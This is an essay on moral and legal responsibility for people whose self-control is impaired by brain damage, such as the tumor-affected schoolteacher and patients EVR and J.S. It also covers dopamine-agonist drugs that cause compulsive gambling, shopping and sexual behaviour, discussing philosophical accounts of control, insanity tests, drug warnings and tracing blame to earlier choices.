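J.S. knew the rules. In one test, he judged all nine moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and all nine breaches of convention, such as talking in class, to be impermissible. But he considered the two kinds almost equally serious, and he thought the breaches of convention would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Children can usually tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by the age of three. He also missed nearly every breach that no explicit rule covers, such as a stranger checking a baby's diaper.

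Blair and Cipolotti suggest that people ordinarily avoid such behavior because they expect others to be angry, and that J.S. had lost either this expectation or the ability to use it. This explains his test results well, but it is less clear that it explains the wheelchair incident. He correctly attributed fear to characters in only one of nine stories, so he may not have fully grasped that the woman was afraid, but her screams would have been hard to misunderstand.

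Somatic markers do not explain J.S.'s behavior, because he performed normally on the gambling task. Blair and Cipolotti don't claim that their explanation covers EVR. They think his bankruptcy was probably due to a more general problem with planning or making decisions. "Acquired sociopathy" may therefore name several conditions that produce similar behavior, and it would be a mistake to excuse or blame everyone given that label alike.

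### Damage in infancy, and Phineas Gage

EVR and J.S. had decades to learn how to behave before their brains were damaged. In 1999 researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose brains were damaged before they could learn this. A vehicle had run over one, a 20-year-old woman, when she was 15 months old. Surgeons had removed a tumor from the right frontal lobe of the other, a 23-year-old man, when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. She stole, lied constantly and was violent toward others. He ran up large debts, stole and sometimes assaulted people, and neither of them showed guilt.

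Both had normal intelligence, and both did badly on the gambling task, as patients injured in adulthood usually do. But unlike EVR, they also did badly on the moral judgment interview. They discussed the dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, which is typical of a ten-year-old. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes a similar pattern in other research, in which earlier damage tends to have milder effects on thinking in general but more severe effects on social and moral reasoning. Two patients are a small sample, but their contrast with EVR suggests that people need this part of the brain more to acquire moral knowledge than to retain it. We can accuse EVR of ignoring what he knew, but that accusation is much harder to make against someone who never learned it.

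Gage is a weaker example than any of these patients because nobody tested him, and most of the evidence comes from short reports by his doctor, John Harlow, who published the fullest one twenty years after the accident. In the usual account, Gage stopped caring about other people's feelings and his own commitments. But he later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years. The historian Malcolm Macmillan argues that he must have been able to plan, keep to a schedule and get along with passengers, and therefore that he had partly recovered. This evidence is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gage could never be reliable again, and it suggests that permanent brain damage does not always cause permanent incapacity.

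### Whether these patients really think it is wrong

EVR's case has led philosophers to argue about motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong necessarily has some motivation not to do it. Other motives can outweigh this motivation. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, someone who thinks lying is wrong might still lie about having prior commitments, but they must have had some motive to be honest.

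In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) calls patients with ventromedial damage "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She argues that they have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgments but are not inclined to act on them. An internalist could reply that the patients only report what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can explain what counts as a sin. Michael Cholbi suggests instead that the patients can reason from moral claims without believing them.

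In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) objects that someone who accepts only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong could not say whether selling people is wrong. These patients answer such questions as everyone else does. She compares them with patients with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories but keep their old ones. No one doubts that those patients believe what they remember. Similarly, she thinks, people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and damage there disconnects moral beliefs from emotion and motivation. The patients injured in infancy fit this proposal well.

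Roskies says that patients with ventromedial damage, unlike psychopaths, seem able to distinguish moral rules from conventions, but J.S. could not. His amygdala was probably damaged too, so she could argue that he is not a clear test of her claim. Moral knowledge may also depend on social knowledge that ventromedial damage impairs. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers tested 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and to the side in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion.

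Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the patients do have some moral motivation. She thinks that when they are deciding what to do, they form weaker judgments than other people about what they ought to do. Their moral motivation is correspondingly weaker, and their desires for larger and more immediate rewards outweigh it.

Leary's interpretation seems the more cautious one. EVR gave his good answers in a laboratory, with nothing at stake, and nobody knows what he thought he ought to do when he put his money into a bad business. For questions of blame, it may not matter much who is right. EVR's knowledge either did not move him, as Roskies holds, or was faint just when he needed it, as Leary holds. Neither view describes him as seeing clearly that he was doing wrong and simply not caring enough to stop. But weak moral motivation does not show that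 someone lacks control. Plenty of healthy people with weak consciences behave well out of habit or fear, and we blame them when they don't.

### Recognizing reasons and reacting to them

We therefore need an account of how much control someone must have to be responsible. The best-known one is in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They focus on the mechanism, which is their term for the process that led to the act, such as deliberation or habit. To find out whether a person had control, we ask what the person would have done if the same mechanism had operated but there had been different reasons for acting.

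Suppose Anna skips work to watch a football match. We would be too strict if we held her responsible only when she would recognize and act on any good enough reason to go to work, because that would excuse anyone who knowingly gives in to temptation. Requiring only that she would do so in some possible situation is too lenient. A man who would call off a murder only if his victim were wearing a green hat would meet that standard, though he is plainly not in touch with reasons.

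Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to divide the capacity into two parts and require more of one than the other:

- *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognize reasons. It must be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognize have to form an understandable pattern and must include some moral ones. Someone who would treat a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay at home, but not a price of $2,000, fails this requirement.
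- *Reactivity* is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognizes. Here they require only that the same mechanism would lead the person to act differently in at least one situation where there was a good enough reason to do so.

They call the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which is a separate question. They require so little reactivity because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason could react to any other. If Anna would go to work to avoid being fired, she is able to get herself to work, and it is her own fault if she doesn't go when the reason is less dramatic.

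Alfred Mele objects with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for years. He would leave if it caught fire, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible on that basis for missing his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire would set off a different mechanism, so his leaving in a fire would be no evidence that he could leave on an ordinary day. This may well be true, but they would need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another. Otherwise they could use the same reply to dismiss any counterexample. David Brink and Dana Nelkin have proposed requiring more regular reactivity instead.

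### What the schoolteacher's conduct shows

The schoolteacher seems to have been receptive to reasons. He admitted that his conduct was wrong and recognized why he should hide it. The main sign that he no longer recognized some ordinary reasons is his unconcern when he urinated on himself. The pediatrician who left the door open was probably less receptive, because he did not seem to see his behavior as at all serious.

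The evidence about the schoolteacher's reactivity to reasons is mixed. He hid what he was doing at first, and Shapiro, in *The Curious Case of “Mr. Oft”*, describes his advances to his stepdaughter as subtle. The girl told his wife about them after several weeks. A man who adjusts his behavior to avoid discovery is reacting to some reasons. And if he went to the hospital because he feared he would rape his landlady, as Burns reports, then he acted on a moral reason even when his condition was near its worst.

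In the treatment program, however, he repeatedly propositioned people despite the threat of prison, and it is hard to think of a stronger incentive to stop.

If we apply Fischer and Ravizza's standard literally, he was responsible even for what he did in the treatment program, since one situation in which he would have refrained is enough. That result makes Mele's objection look strong. If we instead require that he could have reacted to a reasonable range of strong incentives, he was probably not responsible for it.

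The tumor had presumably been growing before he reached the hospital, and his self-control appears to have worsened as it did. He hid his collection of pornography, which shows that he could control how he went about collecting it, though perhaps not whether he did. So the evidence that he could not help himself is weakest for the period when he committed his most serious wrong, making advances to his stepdaughter. His behavior in the hospital does not show that he was just as helpless months earlier. For that earlier period, reduced blame seems more plausible than no blame.

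J.S. raises a different problem because he recognized some kinds of reasons but not others. In a doctoral thesis, Baxter (2017) argues that psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on the kinds of reasons they cannot respond to. By the same reasoning, we might excuse J.S. for not noticing that he was annoying people but still blame him for hitting nurses, which he knew was forbidden. This approach is sensible, but it depends on how much he understood, because someone who thinks hitting a nurse is about as bad as talking in class has missed the main reason not to hit her.

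Shoemaker has argued that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons and so not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replies that this argument relies on several ambiguous terms, including "insensitivity to reasons". Once these terms are clarified, he says, the argument either switches between meanings or conflicts with the evidence. The ambiguity matters because, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, failing to recognize a reason and recognizing it without being moved by it are different incapacities. Some philosophers doubt that blame requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons at all. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, explains that psychopaths are important in this dispute because they resemble responsible agents in acting deliberately.

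### Executive capacities

In *Responsible Brains* (2018), William Hirstein, Katrina Sifferd and Tyler Fagan try to describe self-control in terms closer to neuroscience. They argue that responsibility depends on executive functions, the processes people use to direct attention, make and monitor plans, switch between tasks and inhibit actions. A responsible person needs a "minimal working set" of these, but need not have used them on the occasion in question. A driver with normal executive functions who fails to check a mirror can be at fault because she could and should have paid attention.

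This account fits the schoolteacher quite well. He could plan, at least at first, but he was increasingly bad at inhibiting his actions, and executive functions without working inhibition arguably fall below the minimum. The account also helps with someone like EVR, who had trouble running his life rather than resisting temptation.

In *Author's Reply*, Sifferd and Fagan (2021) respond to critics who think that facts about brain function have no moral implications by themselves. The critics have a point about the word "minimal", because a neuropsychologist can measure how well someone inhibits responses, but how much inhibition is enough for blame is a moral judgment. The measurements are still relevant, just as we need to know how fast a driver was going even though her speed alone doesn't tell us whether she was reckless.

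C.L.A.'s case raises a more practical difficulty. He behaved normally despite failing two tests that require people to suppress an obvious response. The Stroop test typically involves naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and the Hayling test involves finishing a sentence with an unrelated word. J.S., who attacked people, failed the Hayling test but passed the Stroop test. Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan could reply, probably correctly, that a few minutes of testing in a quiet room are a poor guide to how someone controls himself when he is frustrated. But then we can't use such tests to decide who is responsible, and have to go back to looking at how the person behaved.

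### Impulses that people cannot resist and impulses that they do not resist

Someone who gives in to an impulse may have been unable to resist it, or may have been able to resist but did not. The act looks the same to an observer, but the two cases differ in what would have happened if the person had tried harder, used a strategy such as leaving the room, or had more to lose.

Lawyers sometimes ask whether the defendant would have done the same thing with a policeman at his elbow. The schoolteacher came close to doing so in the treatment program. By contrast, the patient in *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* said that he could not stop himself from approaching younger women, but he described doing so when he was alone. He was religious and ashamed of these advances. If he never made them in company, then company was enough to restrain him,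 and the impulse was not always irresistible. His injury also occurred about forty years before the advances began, so it is less certain that the damage explains them.

The policeman test can mislead, though. Someone who can hold their breath for half a minute while a policeman watches still cannot hold it for an hour. Similarly, a man might be able to suppress an urge whenever his wife is in the room and yet be unable to suppress it for months on end. Blame depends on whether he could have refrained in the circumstances he actually faced, with the amount of effort we can fairly expect of him. This ability comes in degrees, and some impulses are resistible but very hard to resist. In 1982 the American Psychiatric Association compared the line between irresistible and unresisted impulses to the line between twilight and dusk. The lack of a sharp line is a good reason to be modest about difficult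 cases, but it does not show that there is no difference between the two kinds of impulse.

### Insanity tests for someone who knows but cannot conform

Courts use different tests for insanity. English judges set out the M'Naghten test in 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of murdering the prime minister's secretary. Under this test, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind left him unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. The American Law Institute proposed a broader test in its Model Penal Code of 1962, under which a defendant is not responsible if a mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct or to conform his conduct to the law.

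The schoolteacher would probably not qualify under M'Naghten, because he knew what he was doing and that it was wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, he would have a serious argument that he could not conform his conduct to the law, particularly in the treatment program. He could not have made this argument at his trial, because nobody knew about the tumor. Virginia courts also recognize a defense of irresistible impulse, but only for someone whom disease has totally deprived of the power to restrain his act. The schoolteacher's careful concealment would have made such a total loss of control hard to prove.

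The two tests also differ in the understanding they require. M'Naghten uses the word "know", while the Model Penal Code uses "appreciate", which many lawyers take to mean having some grasp of why the act matters. J.S. could say that hitting people was forbidden, so he would have difficulty pleading insanity under M'Naghten if the court interpreted "know" narrowly. He could argue under the Model Penal Code that he did not appreciate what was wrong with hitting people.

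After a jury acquitted John Hinckley in 1982 of trying to assassinate President Reagan, Congress removed the ability to conform to the law from the federal insanity test in 1984, and several states did the same. Critics of the old test said that psychiatrists could not reliably tell whether someone had been able to control himself. This is difficult to judge. Dropping the question makes the law simpler, but it also means convicting some people who could not have obeyed the law. It is hard to see why being unable to understand a reason should morally excuse someone if being unable to act on it does not.

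### If a tumor excuses, why not every cause?

Some writers think that cases like the schoolteacher's undermine responsibility for everybody. The psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2004 that neuroscience will gradually persuade people that no one deserves punishment, though punishment may still be useful. Sam Harris, in *Free Will* (2012), treats a brain tumor as just a special case of physical events producing thoughts and actions. He thinks that if we fully understood the brain of a healthy murderer, it would seem to excuse the murder as much as a tumor would.

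We can put the argument as follows:

1. The schoolteacher's tumor excuses him.
2. It excuses him because it caused his conduct and he did not choose to have it.
3. Everything that anyone does has causes that they did not choose, such as their genes, their upbringing and the state of their brain.
4. Therefore everyone has an excuse for everything, and no one is responsible.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *Lawmaker Steals Leather Pants* makes a similar argument about a Californian politician caught shoplifting, whose lawyer suggested that a benign brain tumor had impaired her judgment. In future, lawyers may be able to point to a misrouted synapse or a chemical imbalance behind any crime, and it hardly seems important that a tumor is larger than a synapse. The post suggests that we may have to either stop accepting tumors as excuses or give up on personal responsibility.

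Denying premise 3 by claiming that some choices have no prior causes doesn't help much, because a choice that happened at random would not be up to the person either. One could also deny premise 1, at least for some of what the schoolteacher did.

Stephen Morse, a professor of law and psychiatry, rejects premise 2. He thinks it is a basic mistake to suppose that causes excuse. In his view, people have an excuse when they lack the capacity to be guided by reasons or when someone compels them to act, for instance by threatening them. A tumor matters only if it produces such an incapacity. On this view the skeptic has misidentified what excuses the schoolteacher, and we cannot extend his excuse to people who have the capacities he lacked. (Morse is himself doubtful about excuses based on loss of control, and thinks that most of the convincing ones are really failures of rationality.)

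Morse is right about premise 2. Suppose a café mistakenly gives a burglar regular coffee instead of decaf, and without the caffeine he would have been too sleepy to go out that night. The caffeine helped cause the burglary and he did not choose to drink it, but nobody would think this excuses him. A spiked drink that left him delirious would excuse him, so whether a cause excuses him depends on what it did to him. A reader of the Uehiro post made a similar point about billiards: we explain a missed shot by a bump in the table, but we don't explain a good shot by the table's being flat.

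Morse's distinction can survive the skeptic's objection that, if prior causes settle everything we do, a healthy thief could not have refrained from stealing either and everyone is incapable. "Could not" has more than one meaning. Someone who speaks French but is sitting in silence has an ability that someone who never learned it lacks, even if prior causes settled that both would be silent. Similarly, the healthy thief has a general capacity to respond to reasons, and he would have left the money alone if the owner had been watching. The schoolteacher apparently lacked this capacity by the time he was in the treatment program, because powerful reasons made no difference to him.

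This answers the argument from tumors, but it doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame. A skeptic can give up premise 2 and argue directly that it is unfair to blame people for what ultimately results from luck. The thief did not choose his capacities, or choose to be someone who would fail to use them on that occasion. Galen Strawson argues that to be truly responsible for what we do, we would have to be responsible for the way we are. That would require an earlier choice by an earlier self for which we were also responsible, and so on without end. Other skeptics compare ordinary people with victims of manipulation. Morse would say that we do not need this ultimate kind of responsibility to justify blame and punishment. Philosophers have long debated whether that is right, and brain tumors provide no new evidence about it.

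As Pernu and Elzein point out, a general argument against free will can't be used to exonerate one particular defendant. We can show that a person lacked control by comparing them with people who have it, but if no one is free, there is no one to compare them with. A general argument could be a reason to reform how we punish everyone, but it would not give the schoolteacher an excuse that his healthy neighbors lack.

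## Drug-induced compulsions and foreseeable lapses

People who take a drug at least know that they are taking it, unlike the Virginia schoolteacher, who did not know that he had a brain tumor. Emma, a British woman, took the dopamine agonist ropinirole for restless legs syndrome and began to gamble and shop compulsively, as if something were controlling her. According to hirado.hu's *„Tönkretette az életem”* (2026), a Hungarian report on a BBC investigation, she reported both her gambling addiction and her ropinirole use on an online form for her doctor's practice. Her doctor did not connect the two, and she did so only after her husband looked up her medication. She has lost at least £30,000. More than 250 people have told the BBC similar stories, including police officers, doctors and the head of risk management at a bank.

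AFP's *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires* describes Jean-Michel, a French patient who learned he had Parkinson's disease in 2017 and became addicted to gambling on his phone in 2023. At worst, he made 500 payments a month of 50 to 100 euros each, and he spent all his savings just as he was retiring.

Patients with drug-induced compulsions usually keep some control over what they do, and a doctor can lower the dose. So we can ask what they, their doctors and the drug companies should have done earlier, as well as whether the patients could have stopped themselves.

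### How the drugs affect learning

People learn the value of a choice partly by comparing what they get with what they expected. Researchers call the difference a prediction error. In a simple model, the person corrects their estimate by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose a bet wins $8 one time in ten and loses $1 otherwise. It loses 10 cents on average, and someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises will come to value it at about minus 10 cents. But someone who learns twice as fast from good surprises as from bad ones will come to value it at about plus 64 cents. They may know the odds and still feel that the next bet is worth making.

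Something like this may happen to patients on dopamine agonists. In *Mechanisms underlying dopamine-mediated reward bias in compulsive behaviors*, Voon, Pessiglione and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of Parkinson's patients, some of whom gambled or shopped compulsively, as they learned by trial and error which choices tended to win or lose. In the compulsive patients, agonists sped up learning from gains and strengthened the prediction-error signal for gains in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuit. The review *Disordered gambling* explains that the drugs weakened this signal in the other patients. This may be why many people take the same drug without trouble. Voon (2017) attributes the disorders to an interaction between the drug and an individual vulnerability. Patients with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems are at higher risk.

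The same group ran a second experiment with a gambling task. The drugs made the compulsive patients take more risks for possible gains but did not change how much they disliked losses. If that is right, a patient can be horrified by what he has lost and still place the next bet. But other researchers found that agonists impaired learning from punishment in patients who had only just started treatment, so the drugs' effect on how patients respond to losses is not settled. The imaging results are also hard to reconcile. According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, agonists increased risky choices in vulnerable patients while *lowering* activity in the ventral striatum. Differences between the tasks may explain the discrepancy, but the general claim that these patients overvalue possible rewards is better supported than any particular account of how the brain produces this effect.

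Some evidence also links dopamine more closely to wanting something than to liking it. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* reviews this evidence and cautions that the scans of dopamine release in these patients come from small groups. The distinction would help explain why people keep gambling long after they stop enjoying it.

### How many patients develop a disorder

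Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the best-known figures in 2010. They interviewed 3,090 people in the United States and Canada who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease and found that 13.6 percent had at least one impulse control disorder. Compulsive buying was the most common (5.7 percent), followed by gambling (5.0), binge eating (4.3) and compulsive sexual behavior (3.5). Impulse control disorders affected 17.1 percent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent of the rest.

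This cross-sectional study recorded how many people had a disorder at the time of the interview, so it missed people who had already recovered and people who would develop a disorder later. Doctors also tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more at risk anyway, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) describes a French study that instead followed patients over time. Researchers interviewed 411 people in the first years of Parkinson's disease, then again every year for up to five years. At the start, 306 had no impulse control disorder, and 94 of these developed one. Because many people took part for less than five years, the researchers estimated the five-year risk. It was 46 percent overall, 52 percent for people who had ever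 taken an agonist, and 12 percent for those who never had.

The figure of 12 percent is uncertain, because only 55 of the 411 participants had never taken an agonist. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol 2019) gives a range of 5 to 30 percent for that group and 42 to 62 percent for people who had taken one. These ranges do not overlap, so the two groups almost certainly differed. The participants were fairly young for Parkinson's patients, with an average age of 62, which may have raised the overall rate.

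In the same study, 30 people with a disorder stopped taking agonists, and after a year half of them were free of it. This supports the view that the drugs caused the disorders, but the other half still had problems. Some patients cannot stop because their movement gets much worse or because withdrawal brings on panic attacks, depression, pain and cravings for the drug. A compulsion that is reversible in principle may therefore be permanent for a particular patient.

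### People who do not have Parkinson's disease

People treated for restless legs syndrome develop the same disorders, although they do not have Parkinson's disease and generally take lower doses. Parkinson's itself affects the brain's dopamine circuits, so it might cause some of the behavior in patients who have it. Researchers in Germany interviewed 140 patients at a clinic for restless legs and diagnosed impulse control problems in 10. Eight were taking an agonist, and the other two were taking levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine.

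Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 349 studies in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* and found rates of these behaviors between 7 and 40 percent in restless legs patients. The range is wide partly because only 14 of the studies covered this group. A recent study, *Impulsivity and impulse control disorders in restless legs syndrome*, by Frijo, Casoni and colleagues, found compulsive eating in 45 percent of patients (eight or nine of 19) but only 5 percent of controls (one of 19). Everyone with a disorder was taking a dopaminergic drug, which suggests that the drug matters.

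A new guideline from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine tells primary care doctors not to use agonists as a first treatment for restless legs, according to I.M. Matters' *soothing the signs of restless legs syndrome* (November 2025). *Restless Legs Syndrome* (2026), a review in JAMA, gives the same advice, though its reason is that the drugs can eventually make the restlessness worse, which happens to 7 to 10 percent of patients each year. Family doctors in Britain still prescribe them as often as before, according to hirado.hu. The review recommends gabapentinoids instead, which substantially helped about 70 percent of patients in trials, compared with about 40 percent on a placebo. So a restless legs patient often has a reasonable alternative, and will find it easier to give up an agonist than someone who needs it to walk.

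### What patients were told

Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), advised doctors in *Dopamine agonists* (2007) to warn patients about gambling and increased sexual drive. Doctors who prescribed an agonist after that should have known about the risk. Patients often did not know about it, and some who read the leaflet got the wrong impression. The BBC's *'He would have been horrified'* (2026) reported that leaflets for pramipexole described impulsive behavior as "uncommon", meaning it affects fewer than 1 in 100 people. Research had put the rate at about 17 percent for people on agonists, and 14 percent for those taking an agonist as their only Parkinson's drug.

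The regulator admitted the error and said it would change the word to "common". But in leaflets, "common" usually means fewer than one in ten, and anything more frequent is "very common", so the corrected leaflet may still understate the risk. According to Patient Safety Learning, the mistake was already in a leaflet from 2021, and the regulator has begun to review the warnings for all eight drugs of this kind.

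Other regulators have revised their warnings. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published amended wording for ropinirole that adds aggression to the list of symptoms and tells doctors to alert both patients and carers to them. France's regulator, the ANSM, issued a warning in May 2026. According to Destination Santé's *Maladie de Parkinson* (2026), it pointed out that an "undetermined" frequency for these disorders in a leaflet only means that nobody could calculate it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has ordered changes to some labels, including broader warnings for restless legs patients, but Pink Sheet's *Dopamine Agonists* reports that the agency refused requests for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

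### Control that comes and goes

Dopaminergic drugs rarely remove all self-control, which makes it harder to decide who is to blame for what a patient does. A patient who understands that gambling is ruining him and wants to stop can still recognize reasons, but he has lost some of his ability to act on them, and how much he has lost can vary from month to month or even from hour to hour.

The risk of compulsions depends partly on the dose. The French researchers found that higher doses and longer treatment each increased the risk, but Weintraub and colleagues found no relation to dose, and Wolfschlag and colleagues report many similar negative results. People differ in how vulnerable they are, so a dose that is harmless to one patient may cause compulsions in another. The dose is therefore more useful for comparing a patient with himself at an earlier time than for comparing him with other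 people. If Jean-Michel started gambling soon after his doctor doubled the dose, that would be good evidence that the drug had weakened his control, and much stronger evidence than the fact that he took twice as much as his neighbor.

Insight matters too, because someone who recognizes an urge as a problem can take precautions against it. *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson’s Disease* reports that patients with a current disorder were aware of their impulsivity, and that the disorder can occur without poor executive function. So a patient can be good at planning and still unable to resist, and may be depressed because he sees what is happening to him.

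Control also varies from one occasion to the next. Patients alternate between "on" periods, when the medication is working, and "off" periods, when it has worn off and their stiffness returns, and their mood and drive can fluctuate too. Béreau, Krack and colleagues think the uneven delivery of the drugs is one reason the disorders develop (*Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson’s disease*, 2019). A patient might be able to refuse a trip to the casino before the morning pill but not an hour after it. Todd, Schenck and colleagues describe an extreme case, a restless legs patient who shopped at night while asleep and remembered nothing afterwards (*A First Case of Compulsive Amnestic Sleep-Related Shopping Induced by Pramipexole Therapy*, 2026). The shopping stopped when the patient came off pramipexole. Hardly anyone would blame the patient for those purchases,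 but that judgment may not extend to most compulsive shoppers, who are awake when they shop.

Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, control and responsibility in Parkinson's disease patients with impulse control disorders*, asked 11 neurologists, geriatricians and psychiatrists about such patients. The experts thought that the disorders only partly compromised patients' control and decision-making capacity. They were divided or ambivalent about responsibility, and said that control was difficult to assess. By contrast, courts in several Commonwealth cases appear to have accepted that the defendant's impulses were irresistible and his responsibility totally compromised. In one of these cases, only three experts testified, and the prosecution did not contest their evidence. Dawson and colleagues suggest that prosecutors should bring their own experts.

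Eleven people is not many, and their opinions do not establish how much control any particular defendant had. But total loss of control is probably unusual. If so, a patient will often deserve some blame for what he did, though less than a healthy person would.

### Tracing a lapse to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who can no longer brake in time is still responsible for hitting a cyclist, because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. We hold someone responsible for an act they did without adequate control because it was a foreseeable result of an earlier choice they did control.

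Tracing would be unfair without a foreseeability requirement. If a woman has her first epileptic seizure while driving and crashes, nobody would blame her, even though her decision to drive led to the crash. We would blame her if it was her third seizure and her doctor had told her not to drive.

It is less clear how precisely the person must be able to foresee what happens. Manuel Vargas, in "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), imagines a teenager called Jeff who deliberately turns himself into a jerk to become popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off some employees without noticing how callous he is being. Vargas argues that we cannot trace Jeff's responsibility for this to his teenage decision, because no teenager could foresee it. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to foresee that he would treat people badly.

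Fischer and Tognazzini seem right about Jeff, but even their looser standard can excuse a patient who received a vague warning. According to hirado.hu, leaflets for ropinirole mentioned increased libido and altered sexual interest, but not "deviant behavior". Someone who reads about increased libido might expect some awkwardness in his marriage, but most people would not foresee that they might go on to abuse a child.

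### One patient in four situations

Suppose Ruth, who takes pramipexole for Parkinson's disease, is the treasurer of a sailing club. One night she loses $6,000 of the club's money at an online casino. How much we should blame her depends on what happened before that night.

First, suppose nobody warned her. She had no reason to think a pill for her stiffness could make her gamble, so we can't trace the loss to an earlier choice. Her blame then depends on how much control she had when she placed the bets. She probably had some, and she knew the money belonged to the club. She deserves some blame, but much less than a healthy treasurer who did the same.

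Suppose Ruth's neurologist had clearly warned her before she started the drug. The loss was then foreseeable in a general way, but she was not necessarily wrong to take the drug. She needs to be able to walk and dress herself, which makes it reasonable to take a known risk, whereas a drunk driver could easily have taken a taxi. We can trace blame to an earlier choice only if that choice was wrong. The warning does change what she ought to do next. She should watch for new urges, ask her husband to watch for them too, and not dismiss a sudden interest in poker as a harmless hobby.

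Her situation changes much more once she notices the urges. Say she has been betting her own money for a month and has begun to think about the club's account. She can now foresee this particular loss and prevent it fairly easily by calling her neurologist and letting somebody else look after the money. Calling a doctor also requires a different kind of control from closing a casino website at midnight, because the drug makes gambling attractive but doesn't usually make it hard to ask for help. If she does nothing for months, we can trace the loss to that failure even if she could not have stopped herself on the night. The urges can take a year or longer to fade, so if she calls at once and loses the money while her doctor is still reducing the dose, she is much less to blame, though she should still have given up the account in the meantime.

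Finally, suppose her neurologist asks whether she has been gambling, and she says no because she is afraid he will take her off pramipexole. She has deceived the one person who was trying to prevent the harm, knowing what might happen. If she was in control of herself when she lied, she is almost as responsible for the club's loss as a healthy treasurer would be. Her motive still matters, because it is easier to forgive a lie she tells out of dread of being unable to get out of bed than one she tells because she enjoys gambling.

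### Whether the disorder conceals itself

One objection to this reasoning is that the disorder may impair the capacities Ruth needs to notice and report it. Vidal's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques* reports the ANSM's warning that the symptoms can appear gradually, at any dose and even after several years, "without the patient being aware of it". Some patients also take the medication itself compulsively, which doctors call dopamine dysregulation syndrome. If Ruth has this syndrome, her lie to the neurologist may be another symptom, and we would have to look for an even earlier choice to trace it to.

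Many patients do not disclose their behavior. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues describe, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 percent of patients, but only 17 percent reported it themselves. In a Swedish study, 49 percent of patients had told a doctor about their behavior. In a Danish study, between 5 and 26 percent had told a health professional or a relative.

But patients who stay silent may still have insight. Commenting on the French study, the neurologist Laura Boylan said that patients may not tell their doctors about the behavior because they are ashamed, do not realize it has anything to do with Parkinson's disease, or do not consider it a problem. These reasons call for different judgments. Someone who is ashamed knows that something is wrong, and we can ask why he did not get help. Someone who has never heard of the side effect may have just as much insight but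 no reason to mention his gambling to a neurologist. The objection applies best to patients who sincerely see no problem, if the drug is the reason.

A recent Scandinavian study suggests that insight is often intact. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires to survey 42 patients taking pramipexole or ropinirole and a caregiver of each, usually their partner. Patients did not consistently report fewer problems than their caregivers did. Five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder, but only two of their caregivers rated them that high. The other three patients reported hypersexuality that their caregivers had apparently not noticed. Staubo and colleagues speculate that the worst affected patients hide their behavior from their families, and perhaps from their doctors, out of shame or because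 they want to keep the drug. Patients who report a problem on a questionnaire but hide it at home must be aware of it.

The study was small and left out anyone with signs of cognitive impairment. Its patients had also been ill for less time than the Swiss patients, which may be why the results were so different. We therefore can't assume either that a patient who hid his behavior knew what he was doing or that he didn't. It would help to know whether he had deleted his browsing history, told a friend, or looked up his medication online.

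### A tumor that may come back

Similar reasoning applies to the schoolteacher after his first operation. Nobody could have foreseen what the tumor would do the first time. Once he had recovered, he knew what it had done, and if his surgeons told him it might grow back, he was in much the same position as a patient who has been clearly warned. He ought to have gone to his follow-up scans, reported any headaches or unwanted urges immediately, and made sure he was not alone with children if either symptom returned.

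About a year later he was secretly collecting pornography again. If he noticed the urges while he could still have called his doctor and chose to hide them, the relapse was at least partly a result of that choice. He may then be more to blame for the relapse than for his advances to his stepdaughter, even though the advances were far worse. But he had less reason than Ruth to hide his symptoms, because the tumor gave him no benefit. His silence is therefore slightly better evidence than hers that his judgment had already begun to fail.

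### What courts have decided

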